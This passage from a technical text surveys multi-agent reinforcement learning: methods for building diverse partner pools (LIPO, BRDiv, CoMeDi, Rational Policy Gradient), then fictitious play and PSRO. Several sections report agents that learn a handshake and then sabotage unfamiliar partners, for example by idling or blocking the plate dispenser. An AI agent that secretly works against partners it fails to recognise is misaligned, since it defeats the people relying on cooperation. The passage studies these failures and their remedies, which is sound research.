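Rewarding partners for acting differently, as MEP and trajectory diversity do, can fill a pool with policies that carry out the same plan in different ways. Another approach compares scores, and treats two policies as following different conventions if each does well with its own partner but they do badly together. Researchers therefore train policies to score high in self-play and low in cross-play with the rest of the pool. Cross-play is part of training here, and it pairs policies within one pool rather than agents from separate runs.

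Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, call their version of this idea LIPO. Each member of the pool is a pair of players that train together. The pair $\pi_A$ maximizes

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_A) - \lambda \max_{B \neq A} J(\pi_A, \pi_B),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the maximum, only the most compatible other member counts, so a policy gains nothing from clashing with most of the pool if it duplicates one member.

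In the three-action game with $\lambda = 0.5$, if the pool's only member always plays the first action, a new policy that copies it gets 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and one that always plays the safe third action gets 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A policy that always plays the second action gets 2 − 0.5 × (−2) = 3, so training leads to the other convention. Once both conventions are in the pool, a further policy gets 1 for copying either and 0.5 for playing safe, so it becomes a duplicate. Duplication may also have occurred in a LIPO run in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, where two of the eight resulting pairs preferred tomato and carrot salad and another two preferred chopped lettuce.

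Incompatible policies must differ, because identical policies would score the same with any partner. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) shows that if replacing one partner with another lowers an agent's score by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, the two partners' policies are more than $\epsilon$ apart on the paper's similarity measure. The reverse doesn't hold, since policies can behave differently and still work together. LIPO therefore also feeds each policy a random number and rewards behaviour that reveals the number, so that a policy varies in how it carries out its convention.

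The penalty can also find conventions that ordinary training misses. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) shows this in a game where two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. One reward depends on only two of the six choices, so 16 of the 64 possible sequences earn it. Another requires one exact sequence. Self-play finds the common reward. With a penalty weight of 1, a second policy that earned the same reward would have a net score of zero, and over ten runs the second policy consistently found the rare one. When the researchers instead rewarded two policies for having different action probabilities, both almost always settled on the common reward, which they could earn with different sequences.

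LIPO trains the whole pool at once. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) warns that this can make training unstable. Sarkar and colleagues instead add one policy at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the penalty depends only on what the new policy does.

### Best-response diversity

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, start from what the final agent has to learn. Partners that call for the same response teach it nothing extra, however differently they behave. Their method, BRDiv, trains $K$ partners together with a best response to each, and records in $C_{ij}$ the score of partner $i$ with the best response to partner $j$. It then maximizes

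$$\sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} \left[(C_{ii} - C_{ij}) + (C_{ii} - C_{ji})\right] = (2K-1)\sum_i C_{ii} - 2\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side follows from counting how often each entry appears. Dividing it by $K(2K-1)$ gives the average self-play score minus $\frac{2K-2}{2K-1}$ times the average cross-play score. With four partners, this weight is 6/7. BRDiv therefore resembles LIPO with a weight just under 1, except that it penalises the average cross-play score instead of the highest.

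Rahman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, two players on a small grid must meet in one of four corners, two of which give higher rewards. In the second, they must collect three objects together, which they can do in six orders. In the third, they chop a tomato, blend a carrot and serve both on a plate. A learner then played with new teammates by estimating which pool member each one resembled and using the best response to that member.

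In the first two games, learners trained with BRDiv pools scored significantly higher than those trained with pools from trajectory diversity, independent training, or a related method called Any-Play. In the cooking game, the BRDiv-trained learners did worse than the others when their teammates were hand-written cooks that could do only part of the job. BRDiv's own pairs finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, while some of the trajectory-diversity pairs took more than 150 because they hesitated or stopped working. Learners that had trained with these slower partners were better prepared to finish the dish alone.

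BRDiv's partners thus differ in their conventions but not in skill. Fictitious Co-Play gets variety in skill from its early checkpoints. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) objects more broadly that these measures of diversity are rules of thumb, and that maximising them can miss partners the final agent needs to train with.

### Handshakes and sabotage

A policy can also get a low cross-play score without following a different convention. It only has to recognise an unfamiliar partner and then stop cooperating. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this works in Overcooked:

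1. At the start of the game, the blue cook puts a plate in an odd place.
2. A green cook from the same pair has learned to pick it up. Any other green cook leaves it there and goes on fetching onions.
3. If the plate has moved, the blue cook works normally. If it hasn't, the blue cook sabotages the rest of the game, for instance by doing nothing.

The opening exchange is called a handshake. It takes the pair a few seconds in self-play and brings the score with everyone else close to zero. The sabotage does not lower the pair's self-play score, because the pair never reaches a state where the plate stays put. Two pairs could therefore divide the cooking in exactly the same way and still look completely incompatible.

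Such partners add little to a pool because the final agent can do well with them only by learning their handshakes, which no person would use. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged that LIPO gives agents a reason to act against anyone who behaves differently, and that its agents might therefore be unsuitable for playing with people. They expected an adaptive agent trained with these partners to become more compliant, and later reported that agents trained with LIPO pools in Overcooked were more robust than those trained with other pools. A pool can evidently still be useful when its partners sabotage each other, but a low cross-play score is poor evidence of variety because sabotage also lowers the score.

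### Reinterpreting the past in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured how common sabotage is and proposed a way to prevent it. They started from four existing Hanabi agents. Three resembled the rank, colour and human-imitating partners from the off-belief learning tests, and the fourth was an off-belief agent. They then trained new agents to be incompatible with each of the four. Their baseline was a simplified form of LIPO, which plays a quarter of its training games with the existing agent and reverses the reward in those games.

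Their own method, Adversity, builds on off-belief learning, in which the program replaces the player's real hand with an imagined one at every turn. Most of the time, Adversity takes an ordinary off-belief step. With probability $\lambda$, it instead draws the imagined hand as if the existing agent had made all the past moves, lets that agent reply, and reverses the sign of the reward. The new agent sees the same history in both cases, so it cannot work out from the history which partner will reply. It can lower the existing agent's score only by choosing moves that this agent will misread.

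The probability $\lambda$ starts at 0.25 on the first level of training and reaches zero by the fifth. From that level on, training is ordinary off-belief learning, but each level builds on the one below, so the incompatible conventions persist.

Cui and colleagues counted it as sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The table gives the number of sabotages per game with the existing agent, and the average score when new agents from separate runs play together.

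| Trained to differ from | Sabotages, baseline | Sabotages, Adversity | Score between runs, baseline | Score between runs, Adversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-hint agent | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Colour-hint agent | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Human imitator | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Off-belief agent | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

Both methods produced agents that scored about 24 on average in self-play. Off-belief agents make about 0.06 such plays per game in self-play, so Adversity's figures are close to the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets. The baseline's count is lower with the colour-hint agent because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. In those games, the baseline agent plays cards it knows nothing about, which the strict definition doesn't count.

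Scores with other partners confirm the difference. A baseline agent trained to be incompatible with the rank-hint agent scored 0.00 with it and 1.09 or less with the other three existing agents. The corresponding Adversity agent had learned to mark playable cards with colour hints. It scored 2.21 with the rank-hint agent but 19.84 with the colour-hint agent and 20.57 with the off-belief agent, as one would expect from a real difference in conventions.

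Adversity requires players to take turns and see each other's actions. It also relies on hidden information, so it doesn't work in the original Overcooked. The researchers consider it hard to scale to a large pool because it takes so much computation.

### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues propose a remedy for games where everything is visible. Their method, CoMeDi, trains each new policy $\pi_n$ to maximize

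$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier policy that $\pi_n$ works best with, and $J_M$ is the score in a third kind of game, called mixed-play. The program picks a random time step in each mixed-play game. Until then, it chooses every action of either player from $\pi_n$ or $\pi^*$ at random. From that step on, both players follow $\pi_n$, and only the rewards from this second part count.

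In the handshake example, the blue cook can now find an untouched plate in a game where its partner is about to cooperate. Sabotage there lowers the mixed-play score, so if $\beta$ is large enough, the policy does better by working normally after a failed handshake. The method works only if handshakes lower the score. If the players have signals that don't affect the score and have no other use, they can repeat a handshake at every step, and mixed-play no longer discourages sabotage.

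The researchers tested different values of $\beta$ in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and each must move one or two positions on each of two turns. They gain a point each time they land on the same position, and the game ends with a penalty if either steps off the line. An ordinary self-play policy happened to favour moving right, and the table describes a second policy trained to differ from it.

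| $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play with the first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With a left-favouring player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second policy sometimes sabotaged the game by stepping off the line. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the second policy reached the maximum self-play score and worked best with a hand-written player that favours moving left, the convention the first policy lacked. With a weight of 1, it reached a perfect score with the first policy in 24% of their games, a sign that the pool was losing variety.

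For a study with people, the researchers trained pools of eight policies in two Overcooked kitchens. For each pool, they trained one agent to imitate each pair's self-play and also score well in its own self-play. Twenty-five people recruited online played two 40-second rounds with each agent. The table shows the scores for Coordination Ring. ADAP is a pool whose members earn a reward for having different action probabilities.

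| Agent | In self-play | With people |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 5.36 | 3.68 |
| Cross-play penalty without mixed-play | 3.06 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Ordinary self-play | 3.47 | 2.08 |

The CoMeDi agent scored significantly higher than each of the other agents ($p < 0.001$). A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly below the CoMeDi agent's score ($p = 0.045$). In Cramped Room, the CoMeDi agent again scored highest, with 4.72 against 4.28 for the agent without mixed-play, and both significantly outscored the expert.

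These results reflect more than adaptability. The CoMeDi agent also performed much better than the others in self-play in Coordination Ring, which alone would help it with any partner. Each method contributed only one agent per kitchen, so luck in training may also have affected the results. A classifier trained to tell the eight conventions apart matched 20 of the 25 people most often to the first, which is the ordinary self-play policy. But no one followed a single convention throughout, so the other seven may have helped the agent handle departures from the usual pattern. The agent has no memory of earlier moves, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke the flow they had established.

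### Rational Policy Gradient

Adversity and mixed-play are both designed to keep a policy from identifying its partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues argue in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) that this doesn't address the underlying problem. They give a one-move example in which the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and both receive the amount shown.

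| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two sensible pairs play A with C and B with E. Each pair scores 1 in self-play, and players from different pairs score 0 together. If the second player in the first pair switches from C to D, that pair's self-play score falls to 0.9, but the player now scores −1 with a partner who plays B. An objective that adds the two self-play scores and gives each cross-play score weight $-\lambda$ totals 2 for the sensible pairs and $1.9 + \lambda$ after the switch. Any $\lambda$ above 0.1 therefore gives D the higher total, even though C scores more than D whatever the partner does. Hiding the partner's identity can't prevent this sabotage, because the game ends after one move and the player never has a chance to recognise its partner.

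Lauffer and colleagues add a condition. If $O_i$ is the adversarial objective for agent $i$, such as a low cross-play score, then training should solve

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. They call a policy rational if it meets this condition. D fails because it is not a best response to any way of choosing between A and B.

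Checking every possible partner would be impractical, so their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator is trained to play so that the agent, by learning to respond well, ends up with the property the researchers want. For example, if they want agents that score poorly with the rest of the pool, one manipulator might collect only red coins, so that its agent learns to collect red coins while another agent learns to collect green ones.

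One update, with parameters $\theta_i$ for agent $i$ and $\theta_i^M$ for its manipulator, has four steps:

1. Copy every agent and let the copy learn from games with its manipulator for one or more steps. A single step gives $\theta_i' = \theta_i + a\, \nabla_{\theta_i} U(\theta_i, \theta_i^M)$, where $U$ is the score and $a$ is the step size.
2. Let the updated copies play with one another and measure the adversarial objective $O_i(\theta_1', \dots, \theta_m')$.
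3. Change the manipulator in the direction $\nabla_{\theta_i^M} O_i(\theta_1', \dots, \theta_m')$. This gradient passes through step 1, because $\theta_i'$ depends on how the manipulator played.
4. Let the real agent take one learning step with its manipulator.

The researchers discard the manipulators after training. An agent is never rewarded for a low score, so its score with others falls only as a side effect of learning to play well with some partner.

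Because an agent trains mostly with its manipulator, it might fail with other agents only because it hasn't practised with them, and a manipulator could exploit this. The program therefore also gives a small weight to games in which the agent tries to score well with the agents it will later meet. A weight of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding different conventions, and 0.1 to 0.2 for making agents robust. If the weight is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

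The condition is weaker than it sounds if some partner can hold the score at zero whatever the agent does, because every policy is then a best response to that partner, including one that sabotages strangers. In practice, training probably rules this out, since an agent learns nothing from a manipulator with which it can't score. But Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that RPG converges to rational policies.

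### Why high cross-play can be the right answer

The researchers compared three ways of training a varied pool in Cramped Room. Plain adversarial diversity, which penalises cross-play without protecting against sabotage, is essentially LIPO's approach.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

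Recordings of the games show that when agents from the first two pools met an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a soup. By the usual measure, this blocking made it look as if the first two methods had found completely different conventions, while RPG had found none. Cramped Room allows very little variation in conventions, as Gessler and colleagues' results had already suggested, so a method that looks for real incompatibility should find hardly any.

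The score of 240 is slightly inflated, because the RPG agents had some practice with each other during training. CoMeDi's score of 2 is consistent with its good results with people, because people played with an agent that had imitated the pool's policies in self-play, where no sabotage occurs, rather than with the policies themselves.

RPG can find incompatible conventions where they exist. In the game STORM, two players collect red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet and exchange coins of the same colour. RPG's agents learned to prefer different colours. When they met, each began with its preferred colour, then responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin for part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents instead drove the cross-play score to zero. When the researchers added a square that costs both players points while anyone stands on it, CoMeDi's agent went there on purpose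 in cross-play, but RPG's agents avoided it.

Lauffer and colleagues also compared agents from five separate runs of each method. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents trained with a low entropy coefficient could not work at all with those trained with a higher one. RPG agents did almost perfectly with every partner when their job was to pick up the onions the partner passed across. They also had much higher cross-play scores than self-play agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. An entropy coefficient above the 0.05 used for self-play might have narrowed the gap here too.

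### Using the method as an attack

The same algorithm can search for weaknesses in a finished agent. The researchers freeze the agent and train a partner to lower its score, but require the partner to be rational. Without that requirement, the search is pointless in a cooperative game, because a partner can always ruin the score by doing nothing.

In Cramped Room, the search found a partner that cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent's policy depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the new partner moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise is reasonable, so the failure reveals a real weakness in the agent. It also qualifies the finding that this kitchen has little room for different conventions. The choice of direction may be trivial, but an agent that has never seen the alternative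 can still fail almost completely.

A variant of the attack maximizes regret, which is how much more some other agent could score with the partner than the tested agent does. The researchers tried both attacks in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's position.

| How the agent was trained | Score in training | After score-lowering attack | After regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
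| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against score-lowering partners, with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against high-regret partners, with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The agent trained with the diversity method had done very well in Overcooked, but it was barely more robust to the regret attack than an ordinary self-play agent. Its score of 0.96 after the other attack shows only that the other attack failed to find the weakness. Agents trained directly against adversarial partners were much more robust, though the strongest of them had trained against the same kind of partner that the regret attack produces.

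RPG is also slow to train. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long to train as self-play in these experiments, and adding manipulators made it another three times slower. The gradients that pass through another agent's learning are noisy, so each update needs many games. All the tests used small networks or simplified games, including versions of Hanabi with three or four colours and agents without memory. None of them measured how well the agents play with people.

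### Choosing partners by regret

The pool-building methods above make partners incompatible with one another. Other methods look for partners that the agent in training can't yet handle. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* repeatedly trains new partners to score well among themselves and badly with the current agent, then trains the agent to work with all the partners generated so far. Each round targets a gap in what the agent has learned, so less training is spent on conventions it already knows.

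*ROTATE* (2025) bases this search on regret. For an agent $\pi$ and a partner $\sigma$, the regret is

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \sigma) - J(\pi, \sigma).$$

A partner that nobody can score with has zero regret, so the search gains nothing by producing one. Unlike methods such as BRDiv, ROTATE measures regret for the agent being trained, keeps generating partners as that agent improves, and measures regret from later states of the game as well as from the start. The researchers credit these changes for its better results.

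Regret doesn't rule out handshakes. A partner that cooperates only after the right signal has high regret, because an agent that knows the signal does well with it and the agent in training doesn't. According to Lauffer and colleagues, ROTATE ran into sabotage, and its designers tried to prevent it by mixing states from self-play and cross-play, much as CoMeDi does. The mixing makes it harder for a partner to recognise a stranger, but the one-move game shows that it doesn't remove the incentive for sabotage.

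In *Improving Human-AI Coordination Through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by restricting the adversarial search to partners that a generative model can produce. A model trained only on cooperative players is unlikely to generate saboteurs, but it may also be unable to generate conventions that those players never used. RPG doesn't have this restriction, because it allows any partner that is a best response to some policy. Lauffer and colleagues also list unsupervised partner design (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) among the methods that bring adversarial training to cooperative games.

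Training can also be adversarial in how often the agent meets each partner, without changing the partners themselves. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) trains an agent for the worst-case distribution over partners instead of an even mix. In cooking tasks and other games, the resulting agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play, fictitious play or best response to a fixed distribution. Changing the distribution can't make a cooperative partner start sabotaging the game, though it also can't add a convention that none of the partners use. Choosing the distribution by score alone can also favour partners that are bad at the game, whereas choosing it by regret favours partners with which the agent can still improve.

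## Training against past and rival policies: fictitious play and PSRO

In competitive games, each player is supposed to lower the other's score, so sabotage is not a problem. The difficulty is choosing opponents that keep a learner improving. Ordinary self-play always uses the latest version of the opponent, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can fail or progress slowly because the opponents lack variety.

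### Going round in circles

Training each policy only against the previous one can produce a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the first policy always plays rock, the best response always plays paper, the best response to that always plays scissors, and the next always plays rock again. Each policy wins every game against its predecessor, so training seems to go well. But the fourth policy is the same as the first, and every policy loses every game to some opponent. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move with probability 1/3, never appears.

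In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all past policies. If the past policies include $r$ rocks, $p$ papers and $s$ scissors, and $n = r + p + s$, then the expected scores against their average are

$$\text{rock: } \frac{s-p}{n}, \qquad \text{paper: } \frac{r-s}{n}, \qquad \text{scissors: } \frac{p-r}{n}.$$

The table starts from rock and settles ties in favour of the move that beats the latest one.

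| Policies so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | Rock |
| 7 | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 | −1/7 | 0 | Rock |
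| 8 | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 | Rock |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | −2/9 | Paper |

The moves still cycle, but their average converges. It is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors after ten policies, and 34%, 33% and 33% after 100. With $n$ policies, the best response wins only $1/n$ points per game against this average. If ties go to the current move instead, the runs of identical moves get longer and the average approaches one third for each move more slowly. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

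The hundredth policy is still a single fixed move, so an opponent who knows that move will win every time. Only the average of the policies is hard to exploit, so the program has to keep the old policies or some record of how they played.

Fictitious self-play, after which Fictitious Co-Play is named, extends the idea to games too large for exact calculation. It uses reinforcement learning to train each best response against opponents drawn from past policies with equal probability. Neural fictitious self-play, by Johannes Heinrich and David Silver, avoids storing every old policy. One network learns the best response, while a second learns to imitate the first network's past behavior, which approximates the average of the old policies.

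### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives the weak policies from the start of training as much weight as any others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the weights by analysing how the policies do against one another. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

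1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play many games between every combination of the players' policies, and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a whole policy, and solve it. The solution is a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. At the start of every training game, draw the opponent from the other player's mixture. The opponents don't learn during this step.
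5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing table entries, and go back to step 3.

Several older methods are special cases with a particular rule for step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the endless circle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003.

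In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle also starts with rock and adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-move game is to always play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response does better against this mix, so the algorithm stops. It finds the exact equilibrium with three policies, whereas fictitious play was still slightly off after 100.

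### What PSRO guarantees

Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium. For a profile $\sigma$ that gives every player $i$ a mixture $\sigma_i$, Lanctot and colleagues add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right],$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected score and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' mixtures. The sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers divide it by the number of players.

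Double oracle stops when no policy in the full game improves on the current mixtures, which are then an equilibrium of the full game and not just of the table. In a finite game it always stops, because it eventually runs out of policies to add. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), states that PSRO with equilibrium mixtures has the same guarantee as long as training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists.

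The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle had to add every move, and its mixture was as exploitable as possible until it added the last one. The survey reports that exploitability can rise from round to round until the algorithm finishes, and that some sequential games take exponentially many rounds.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this weakness affects every rule that computes the mixture from the payoff table alone. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. The table contains no information about policies outside it, so a response to its equilibrium may barely improve the population as a whole. In some of these games, a rule that used information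 about the full game would need only about as many rounds as there are policies in the equilibrium.

The Global PSRO algorithm gathers some of that information by experiment. In each round, it trains responses to several mixtures. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the best possible mixture would be if that response joined the population. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

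Goofspiel is a game in which players bid cards to win prizes. With 13 cards and the same number of training steps for each method, the best mixture of Global PSRO's policies had an exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium mixtures and 0.132 for the closest of the other methods. These values are estimates because an exact calculation would take too much computation. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the ordinary method was slightly better.

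### What approximation breaks

In a large game, reinforcement learning finds a good response but not necessarily the best one. If it misses an improvement, the algorithm may stop too early. Researchers usually also train an opponent to measure exploitability in large games, so the reported value may be too low for the same reason.

PSRO also randomizes crudely, by picking a policy before the game and following it to the end, while good poker requires careful randomization at many separate decisions. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually became harder to exploit. PSRO still won more against a set of fixed opponents, probably because its policies had trained specifically to exploit other policies' mistakes.

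A policy outside the table's equilibrium has zero probability, so the next learner never practises against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used rules that guarantee every policy a minimum share of the training games. In Leduc poker, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over all policies.

Large-scale programs rarely solve the table exactly. Online double oracle, for example, gives each policy a weight, multiplies it by $\exp(\eta u)$ after every round, where $u$ is the policy's latest score and $\eta$ the learning rate, and plays policies in proportion to their weights. When a new policy arrives, it sets all the weights equal again, losing what it had learned about the old ones. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, instead give the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. After $\tau$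 rounds, this is

$$w(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\eta\, \tau\, u(\pi, \bar{\sigma})\right),$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average of everything the opponent has played. One evaluation against this average is enough, because a policy's total score over the past rounds is $\tau$ times its score against the average. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each 1/3.

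With exact best responses in Kuhn poker, this method needed about 20 best-response searches to build a population containing an equilibrium, compared with about 55 when the weights were reset. But when the researchers made the responses less accurate by replacing 10% of each response's decisions with random ones, the method became more exploitable than the version with resets in Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel. Reducing the influence of the past reversed this, but they chose how much to reduce it after seeing the results.

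### What it costs, and recent savings

PSRO has to train new policies and also play the games that fill the payoff table. If $N$ players have $M$ policies each after the latest additions, and each table entry needs $K$ games, then the number of new games is

$$\left(M^N - (M-1)^N\right) K.$$

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of four players with ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry. Updating the table takes about 3.4 million games, whereas training one best response takes around 10,000. With two players the same update takes only 19,000, so the table comes to account for most of the games as the number of players grows. The paper's method avoids these extra games by adjusting the mixture based on the results of the training games. It also limits the number of policies each player keeps, which leaves more practice against each one.

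Another 2026 method uses fewer games to train the responses. Ordinary PSRO runs a separate set of training games for each player. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games in which all players follow their current mixtures, then compute every player's response from those recordings. With two players, this halves the number of training games by design. They had to test whether the responses would still be good enough.

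The simple version worked in Kuhn poker, because the recordings covered the whole game. It stalled in Leduc poker, because a good response often leads to situations that the current mixtures never reach. To fix this, each player took some of its actions from the response it was learning. With half the actions chosen this way, the method came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy after 100 rounds. Returning to separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap, and the whole process used 1.1 million training games instead of 2 million. These results are averages over three runs, and the totals exclude the games needed for the payoff table.

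If a share $\delta$ of actions comes from another policy, the final mixture is also provably within $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ of equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the responses and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At the best setting, $\delta = 0.5$, this bound allows an error as large as $R$, so it guarantees nothing, and the only evidence for this setting is experimental.

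### Language models as designers

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models to improve PSRO, by searching for a better way to choose the mixture. The system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly has a language model rewrite the program for this step, tests the result on four small games, and builds on the versions that give the lowest exploitability.

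The best program was complicated, so the researchers removed parts of it and tested the rest on the four training games and 14 others. Removing either of two extra features made little difference on the training games and slightly improved the results on the others. The simpler version they derived, Projection Matching PSRO, compares each policy's score with the plain average over the player's $K$ policies,

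$$g_k = u_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} u_j,$$

adds up these differences over many steps, and gives each policy a probability proportional to its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Standard regret matching works the same way but compares each policy with the current mixture's score. The new method also takes more steps as the population grows.

Both the original program and the simpler one ranked among the top three methods in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. On the test games, the simpler version's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than the original's. Li and colleagues used exact payoffs and exact best responses, so they didn't test either program with the errors that reinforcement learning introduces. They have no proof that either program converges, and both programs come from a single run of the search.

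*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the training step instead. The model receives the rules of the game and the code or a description of the opponents in the current mixture, then writes a program to beat them. The researchers tested this in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns an opponent can exploit. After 20 iterations of PSRO, the version that used AlphaEvolve to refine each program won by 51 points on average and lost by 25 to its toughest opponent. PSRO with neural networks lost by 109 points on average and by 423 to its toughest opponent.

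These figures partly reflect how badly the neural version did. A player that chooses at random loses almost nothing to any opponent, and an older learning method in the same comparison won by 165 points on average and lost by only 16 to its toughest opponent. A simpler version of the new method, which revises each program up to ten times, won by 160 on average and lost by 38 at worst.

### Swapping agents between training runs

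Lanctot and colleagues designed PSRO for games of all kinds, and they also used it on agents that had become too dependent on one another. They started with independent reinforcement learning, in which two agents learn together and each treats the other as part of the environment. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. For each pair they added the two players' rewards and averaged the total over 100 games. If $\bar{D}$ is the average for pairs that trained together and $\bar{O}$ the average for all other pairs, the average proportional loss is

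$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

This is the self-play/cross-play gap as a fraction of the self-play score. The researchers call the effect joint-policy correlation.

The agents moved around a grid and could see 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, and the player who was hit reappears elsewhere. In gathering, each player collects apples. In pathfind, both players receive a point when both have reached their destinations.

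The researchers compared independent learning with deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a faster approximation of PSRO. DCH trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, starting from a random player at level 0. Each level learns against a mixture of policies up to its own level, using copies that may be slightly out of date. The table gives the results for ten levels.

| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, other runs | Loss | DCH, same run | DCH, other runs | Loss |
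|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
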